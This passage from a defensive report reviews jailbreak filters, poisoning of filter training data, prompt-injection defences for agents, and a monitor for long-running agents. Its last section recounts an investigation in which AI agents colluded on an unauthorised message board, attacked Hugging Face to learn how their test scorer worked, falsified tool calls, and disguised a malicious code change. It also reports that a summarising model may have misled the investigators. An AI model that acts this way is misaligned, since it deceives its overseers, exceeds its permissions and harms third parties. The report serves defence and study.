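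The self-labelled filter did badly on attacks unlike any it had been trained on. It caught only 10% of successful attacks from AutoDAN and 14% from GCG, two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically. Piet and colleagues built a second detector, active monitoring, which tests whether the jailbreak in a suspicious prompt also works for other harmful requests. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, a language model removes the harmful request and leaves the surrounding jailbreak. The detector then inserts ten other harmful requests, one at a time, and sends each resulting prompt to a model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, it classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak. This caught 51% of the same AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG attacks. But active monitoring needs a harmful answer to start with, so it is better at finding new attacks for the next filter update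 than at stopping the first one.

### Learning from a single example

LeakSealer's reviewer would see a new attack as soon as it appeared as an outlier, but the reviewer's label would apply only to that record. One example among thousands may have little effect on the classifier.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) had already tested a solution in which a language model writes up to 1,000 variations on each observed attack. Each defence was given one successful example of each of six attack strategies. The best defence, a guard model fine-tuned on the variations, cut the success rate of these strategies more than 240-fold. It cut the rate more than 15-fold for altered versions that it had not been trained on, such as requests in Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher. In the two tests combined, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded with the variations and 12% without them.

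One of the other defences was a simple classifier trained on prompt embeddings, much like LeakSealer's. The variations roughly halved the share of attacks that got past it, but it was less effective than the guard model against altered attacks. An operator could add generated variations to LeakSealer's training data, though detecting leaks would require variations of both the question and the answer, which Peng and colleagues did not test.

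They also warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer can cause serious damage. The shop cannot take back an address once a stranger has it, but a quick update can still protect the other customers.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates a guard model repeatedly as new jailbreaks appear. On most new types, it needed between two and 38 updates to reach its best detection rate, with a median of two, and it did not lose accuracy on familiar prompts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) addresses when to update. Its detector compares incoming attacks with those from known sources and alerts the operator when the overall pattern of attacks changes. An ordinary filter still checks individual prompts.

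### How Cisco releases updates

A new version of a filter can also introduce new mistakes. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Cisco uses to update its commercial filters.

Every night, a program collects research papers and security reports about new attacks and gives each one a priority,

$$P = \frac{T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E}{3},$$

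where *T* reflects the priority of the attack technique, *M* that of the affected models, *S* the credibility of the source and *E* how easy the attack is to carry out. With scores of 5, 4, 2 and 5, an attack would get a priority of 3.8 out of 5. Analysts read the highest-ranked reports first. Cisco can therefore prepare for an attack that none of its customers has yet seen, whereas LeakSealer learns only from attacks in the operator's own log.

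For an urgent threat, an analyst writes a signature, a rule that matches particular patterns in text. Signatures catch fewer variations than a trained model, but Cisco can release them quickly, so they protect customers while the model is still in training. Another program applies the new technique to a collection of harmful requests. This creates training examples similar to the variations in *Rapid Response*.

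Cisco's data platform combines its information about each prompt, including the source, labels from people and models, signature matches, and scores from current and upcoming filters. This helps people find labelling errors before a filter learns from them. Swanda and colleagues argue that the share of harmless prompts mislabelled as malicious must not exceed the operator's target false-positive rate. LeakSealer's labels would fail this test if the shop's target were 0.1%, because the precision and recall of its static stage on ToxicChat imply that it labelled about 1.7% of safe records as malicious.

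Before releasing a new filter, Cisco runs it in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic but cannot block anything. This can reveal unexpected false alarms before they affect customers. Release gates then compare the new filter's false-positive rate, recall and share of flagged prompts with the old one's, to stop Cisco from releasing a worse filter. Cisco moves customers to the new filter gradually, which limits the damage if the tests missed a problem. It also keeps every old version unchanged, so it can switch back at once.

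The shop could do some of this with very little extra software by running LeakSealer's old and new classifiers on the same conversations and having a reviewer read only those where they disagree. If they disagreed on 300 of 100,000 conversations, the review would take about five hours at a minute per conversation. The reviewer would still need to read a random sample to find attacks that both classifiers miss.

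Swanda and colleagues say Cisco's use of the system has shown that it works, but they publish no detection rates or response times. Their account is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as evidence of how often Cisco prevents it.

### Updating without a reviewer

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes a filter that is updated without human involvement. The Self-Improving Safety Framework first checks each prompt against a set of rules. If the prompt passes, the protected model answers and GPT-4o judges the exchange before the user sees it. When GPT-4o finds a violation, the server withholds the answer and GPT-4 Turbo writes a new rule in about two seconds. The rule blocks prompts that either match a text pattern or have embeddings close to that of the original attack.

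Slater tested it in five trials, each starting with no rules and using 520 harmful requests. About seven of the 2,600 requests (0.27%) produced a harmful answer that reached the user. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an average of 240 rules per trial, and these wrongly blocked 4.38% of harmless prompts.

The low success rate is mostly due to GPT-4o, as Slater acknowledges. The rules mainly save time and money, because they take 11 to 15 milliseconds per prompt and GPT-4o takes about a second. In another test, rules written for 260 requests blocked 68.5% of 260 new ones. All the requests came from one data set of plainly worded harmful instructions, so the test does not show whether the rules would block disguised attacks or attacks spread over several turns. Slater also used GPT-4o to measure success, so the count may leave out harmful answers that GPT-4o missed.

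Removing the reviewer makes updates much faster, since the shop would not have to wait for the next batch of labels. Unlike a random forest, a text pattern is also easy to read and switch off, and Slater provides a dashboard for this. But people see a rule only after it has taken effect. One of the published rules blocks prompts that contain "how to" shortly before "pick a lock", so it would also block a customer who asks how to pick a lock for her bike, meaning how to choose one.

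A false alarm can also lead to more false alarms. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrongly flagged eight of 200 harmless exchanges. In live use, each such mistake would lead GPT-4 Turbo to write a rule that might block similar questions. With LeakSealer, a classifier's mistake becomes a label only if a reviewer makes the same mistake, although one wrong verdict on an exemplar can affect a whole cluster.

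### Attackers write part of the training data

Slater warns that an attacker could deliberately provoke rules so broad that they block ordinary users, but did not test this. LeakSealer may have a related weakness. Panebianco and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see past conversations or influence the protected model's training data, but they do not assume that the filter's training data is safe from influence. That data comes from the log, and attackers write part of the log, as all users do. Each update therefore gives attackers another chance to influence what the filter learns, which is called poisoning.

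Attackers write the conversations, but human reviewers label them, so LeakSealer is harder to poison than a filter that learns from its own verdicts. A reviewer who reads a planted request for a customer's address will still mark it as a violation. Piet and colleagues report that self-labelling did not poison their filter because jailbreaks changed slowly, but an attacker who knew about the filter could change tactics more abruptly.

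LeakSealer's reviewer reads few of the records, and attackers can influence which ones. HDBSCAN takes these exemplars from the densest part of a cluster, and anyone can make part of the log denser by sending many similar messages. Attackers could also plant messages that fill the gap between two groups HDBSCAN would otherwise separate, so that attacks and ordinary questions receive the same label. HDBSCAN's distance measure guards against one stray record in the gap, but less well against many.

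An attacker could have an effect by planting a small share of the log. On the ToxicChat map, which covers half of the data set, the cluster of murder puzzles has 41 records. Twenty planted records would make up a third of the enlarged cluster, but only 0.4% of the roughly 5,100 records on the map.

Attackers could try to make the filter miss their attacks or block ordinary customers. At the shop's costs, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point would lose it almost $40,000 per million conversations. Attackers could also waste the reviewer's time. If they sent 1,000 strange messages that all became outliers, reading them would take about 17 hours.

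Hiding a particular attack would be harder than causing disruption, because the attacker cannot see the clusters, the exemplars or the labels. Annamalai and colleagues showed that planted conversations can affect a clustering system's output, but their attack on Clio aimed to extract private details, not to corrupt a filter. Panebianco and colleagues did not test LeakSealer against poisoning, so it is unclear how many planted conversations an attacker would need.

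### Making poisoning harder

The operator can limit how many records each account contributes to a training batch. With a limit of five, an attacker would need at least four accounts to add those 20 records to the murder cluster. The limit would also stop one customer's script from accidentally dominating the batch. But it gives little protection if accounts are free and easy to create, and it cannot work if customers use the assistant without logging in.

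Poisoning is easier to undo if the operator tracks which account sent each record, which exemplars determined its label and which versions of the filter learned from it. If an account later proved malicious, a program could remove its records, have a reviewer recheck the clusters they affected, and retrain the classifier. The hash chains that protect a log from tampering would not help here, because a planted conversation is a genuine record of what a user sent.

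A held-out test set, which the operator never uses for training, can catch damage to the filter before customers notice it. If a new filter does worse on this set than the old one, the operator can investigate before releasing it. But the test would miss a narrow weakness, such as a type of leak too new to be in the set. The operator therefore has to add recent examples while keeping the old ones, and the recent examples also come from users. Reviewers label each test record individually, so an attacker at least can't change one record's label by planting others nearby.

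When a cluster grows suddenly, for example from 40 records to 400 in a month, it is worth having a reviewer read a random sample and check how many accounts the new records came from. The cause will often be harmless, such as a faulty product that hundreds of customers want to return. Holding the cluster back from training until someone has checked it would delay the filter's update, but the current version would keep running.

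A patient attacker could avoid sudden growth by sending a few messages at a time. The operator should therefore compare each new filter with an early version that it trusts, as well as the latest one. If the release gate allows recall to fall by up to one percentage point, a filter that loses half a point every month will pass each comparison with its predecessor and still be six points worse after a year.

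## Agents: defending systems that take actions

Panebianco and colleagues designed LeakSealer for assistants that answer questions. An agent calls tools in a loop, and those calls can do harm even if the agent never writes a harmful answer.

### Why one question and one answer are not enough

Suppose the shop gives its staff an assistant that reads mail and sends replies. An employee asks it to answer a question from Dana, a customer, and to show him the reply before sending it. The assistant might do this in two ways.

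| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for Dana's message | Search for Dana's message |
| 2 | Read it | Read it |
| 3 | Draft a reply | Draft a reply |
| 4 | Show the draft and wait for approval | Send the reply |
| 5 | Send the reply | Show the draft |

Run B breaks the employee's instruction, although each of its steps looks ordinary. LeakSealer would store only the request and the assistant's closing message, which in run B is a polite draft that looks correct. A filter that checks finished answers would also run too late, because Dana already has the mail by then.

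*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar mistake. An internal model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. The instructions for the benchmark it was working on said to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model did so. Programmers publish on GitHub every day, so the action was a violation only because of what the user had said earlier.

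The record therefore has to cover the whole run. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write it as an ordered trace,

$$T = \{I, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_n, a_n, o_n)\},$$

where *I* is the instruction and each step has a thought *r*, an action *a* and an observation *o*, the result that the tool returns. The action has to include its arguments, since a reviewer needs to know who received a message as well as that the agent sent one. An operator that rents a closed model may not get the thoughts.

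Defenders need the trace of a run even if they check its outcome. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, counts a run as successful if the final state of the environment shows that the agent fulfilled the request. This check would catch an assistant that falsely claims to have sent an email, but it wouldn't distinguish run A from run B, because both leave the mailbox in the same state.

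### Grouping traces

The simplest approach for the static stage is to group runs by task. *TraceDance* (2026) did this with 20,000 agent sessions, following Clio. A language model wrote one short phrase for each session's subject area and another for its type of task, and k-means sorted each set of phrases into 20 clusters. Runs A and B would be in the same cluster because they have the same task. This helps a reviewer compare them, but the clusters don't represent the order of the steps, which needs a separate representation.

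*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) turns each run into a string of letters. X stands for looking at something new, V for checking earlier work, P for planning, and E for everything else, including changes to data. Strings are easy to compare, but four letters are too few here. If the assistant shows drafts through a tool call, showing a draft and sending it are both E, so runs A and B both become XXEEE. The method also partly depends on the model it monitors, because the agent reports which steps are P.

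An operator could keep the tools' full names and measure edit distance, the number of steps one must insert, delete or replace to turn one run into another. Turning run A into run B takes two edits. Adding two reading steps to run A also takes two edits, even though there is nothing wrong with reading Dana's older messages. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on designing agent benchmarks, reports that plain edit distance often grouped sequences that differed in important ways, and that giving edits different weights produced more coherent groups. If an edit to a reading step counts as 0.1 and any other edit as 1, the extra reading gives a distance of 0.2, while swapping the last two steps still gives 2.

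HDBSCAN needs only distances between records, so it could cluster traces by edit distance. PCA needs coordinates, which edit distance doesn't provide, so LeakSealer's classifier would need a different input.

Some changes in the order of an agent's calls are normal. In an example from *TraceAegis* (2025), a hospital's agent helps a patient who has ankle pain and psychological distress, and it may consult either orthopaedics or psychiatry first. TraceAegis therefore looks for short sequences of calls that keep the same order in past normal runs, and checks new runs against them. Showing a draft and then sending it could be one such sequence.

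### Detectors that use order and detectors that ignore it

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, first averaged the embeddings of a run's steps and looked for unusual averages, a method close to LeakSealer's. The test runs contained one to three wrong steps that GPT-5 had inserted. The best F1 was 0.69, because one odd step among many barely changes the average.

Advani's own detector reads the steps in order and compresses them into a short summary. It learns to match summaries to tasks and to rebuild the steps from the summary, so a run looks suspicious if its summary doesn't match its task or its steps are hard to rebuild. This raised the F1 to 0.92 and took 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor. Three commercial language models used as judges scored between 0.85 and 0.95 but took more than half a second per run. The detector's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged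 about 5% of normal runs. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more.

Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. A neural network that received the order of the calls, and links showing where one call's result fed into another, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.917. XGBoost, with no information about order, reached 0.975. The text mattered far more than the structure, as the network's score fell to 0.640 when it had only the tools' names, the length of their responses and a numerical code for their arguments.

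The two results are compatible. Zavrak's classifiers learned from labelled attacks, whereas the methods that failed for Advani had no labels. Zavrak kept the maximum of each number in the embeddings as well as the average, so that one odd step could stand out. The attacks in this data change a tool's inputs or outputs, so the order of steps may have added little information. Averages and maximums don't depend on order, so Zavrak's best classifier would give runs A and B exactly the same score if their steps had the same text.

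This is fairly encouraging for LeakSealer, which can use XGBoost and ignores order, as long as its records include each call's arguments and results. But the attacked sessions all came from one model and the harmless ones from eight, so the classifier may have relied partly on differences in the models' styles. The neural network also caught only 37% of attacks that changed only a tool's input, such as a file path. Changing the address a reply is sent to would be an attack of this kind.

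Zavrak also measured how much a random split can inflate a detector's score. A network given only tool names and other metadata scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, and 0.640 when they didn't. All runs of a task therefore belong on the same side of the split, like the paired questions in LeakSealer's PII set.

### Checking before the action

Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, so it can help an investigator but can't stop the agent from sending an email. TrajAD, a language model with 4 billion parameters, works during the run. It was fine-tuned on more than 60,000 runs, half of which contain an error that another model inserted. At regular intervals it reads the trace so far and returns a verdict and the number of the first wrong step. The agent then goes back to the point before the error and tries again.

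An agent can go back and change a draft, but it can't take back an email that Dana has already received. TrajAD examines steps after the agent has carried them out, so in run B it could at best report the mistake. For an action that can't be undone, the filter has to check and approve the proposed call, including its arguments, before the tool runs.

Some defences that Ji and colleagues classify as runtime checks inspect every proposed tool call. One is Task Shield, which did poorly after the change of model described earlier. Another, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. If the second run produces much the same tool calls, the instruction for them probably came from something the agent read, not from the user.

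Checking every call also causes more false alarms. Suppose a filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent. It will interrupt about 7% of harmless seven-call tasks if it checks every call, but 1% if it checks only the call that sends the mail. The operator can therefore reserve the strictest check for tools that send, pay or delete. Ji and colleagues report false-positive rates of about 10% for most of the defences that inspect calls or data.

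The static stage has to produce different labels for such a filter. A classifier trained on complete runs may misjudge unfinished ones, so the operator would have to cut each stored trace just before an irreversible call and label whether that call should go ahead. One verdict per run isn't enough, because the reviewer has to find the first wrong step. Label propagation also becomes harder, since the fourth step of one run may correspond to the ninth of another.

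Liu, Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this labelling by inserting the errors themselves. People checked 500 of the labels and agreed with the marked step in 94.5% of them. But most of the errors are ordinary mistakes, such as repeating steps or continuing after the task is finished, so a shop that trained its filter on them would still need examples of attacks.

### Asking the user first

Some defences ask the user to decide. In IsolateGPT, one model writes a plan and other models carry out its steps, each isolated from the others. If the mail model tries to use the calendar when the plan doesn't include this, IsolateGPT asks the user before continuing. In PFI, one model reads untrusted text, such as incoming mail, and another chooses the tool calls. When the first needs to pass information to the second, the user has to approve it.

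The employee can easily say whether the assistant needs his calendar. He would find it much harder to judge whether text from Dana's mail should reach the model that chooses the next action, because he would have to predict what that model would do with it. A check only for unplanned calls would also let run B pass, because the plan already included sending the reply.

Ji and colleagues did not measure how often users answer such questions correctly. They tested the defences on automated benchmarks and left out the parts that need manual configuration. The experiments on automation bias suggest that users will approve some actions they should refuse, and a user who sees dozens of requests a day will tire like any other reviewer. Asking only before irreversible actions would probably help, as would showing the recipient and full text of a message instead of the agent's description of it.

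### Tasks that change along the way

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that many agent defences look better in tests than they would in use. In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, an agent can plan 91 of the 97 tasks completely before it calls any tool. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan and making it ignore every instruction in the material it reads. Real tasks often contain instructions that the agent needs to follow. A checkout page may tell it to log in first, and *RAISED* gives the example of a site that asks for a code it has just emailed to the user.

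AgentDyn has 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. In each, the agent has to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Li and colleagues combined the tasks with 28 attacks to make 560 test cases. Some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o follow.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
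|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

The first column of results covers only 60 tasks, so one task changes a result by 1.7 percentage points, and PromptGuard2's lead over no defence may be due to chance.

ProtectAI, PIGuard and PromptGuard2 are classifiers that look for injections in tool outputs. With ProtectAI, the agent completed none of its tasks even when there was no attack. Its low rate of successful attacks therefore isn't evidence of a good defense, because an agent that can hardly do anything will rarely carry out an attacker's instructions either. PromptGuard2 interfered little with the agent's work when there was no attack. When it detected an attack, it discarded the tool's entire output, including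 information the agent needed, and more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded.

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything, so it fails when a task changes. DRIFT also starts from a plan but allows some changes to it. It stopped nearly all attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by about half. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama retrained to resist injections, had the best balance between task completion and security, with 53% of tasks completed under attack and 9% of attacks succeeding. However, an operator that rents a closed model cannot use it or other white-box defences.

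Li and colleagues used a single, well-known style of attack and focused on older models because newer ones have probably been trained to resist it. The agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the researchers instructed them to finish without asking. The results therefore don't show how well a defence would work if it could ask the user about a few doubtful actions.

Still, the failure of these classifiers is a reason to use labels from the operator's own traces. A reviewer at the shop can mark a supplier's messages as safe because that supplier always sends a code by mail, but a classifier trained on general examples of injections lacks that information. Panebianco and colleagues did not test LeakSealer on agents, so this advantage is unproven.

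### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

OpenAI has used a similar defence internally. It paused access to its long-running model after the model did things that earlier tests had not predicted. It then turned the observed failures into new tests, much as a static stage turns past records into material for a filter. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it grows. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the session and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

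To test the monitor and the other new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model began exploring other machines without a good reason. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, and OpenAI does not report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. It acknowledges that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. These results are useful evidence that a company can run such a monitor, but not of how well the monitor works.

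### Reconstructing an incident from agents' records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from agents' records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

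They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Those agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

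Examining a single trace would not have been enough here, because the investigators had to match messages to the agents that wrote and read them. LeakSealer's clusters would show only which traces were similar. An operator that runs many agents therefore needs to log which agent's output became another's input.

The choice of records also affected what the investigators could learn. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they took part. Of the 533 agents active there at the time, more than 90% joined the attack.

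The investigators traced 100 random messages back to the transcripts and estimated that even this larger set covered only slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

More seriously, agents had falsified some of the tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified calls, because it protects an entry only after it has been written. The operator needs a separate program, beyond the agent's reach, to record what each tool did.

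Human review was the hardest part to adapt from conversations to agents. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens, so reading even one exemplar per cluster would be impractical. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected extracts themselves.

GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make the deception clear. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled the investigators on purpose. An operator that lets a model summarise traces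 for its reviewers faces the same risk, and the reviewers' labels can be no more accurate than the summaries.

METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95% of the agents, and METR had no access to it. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier estimated that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.
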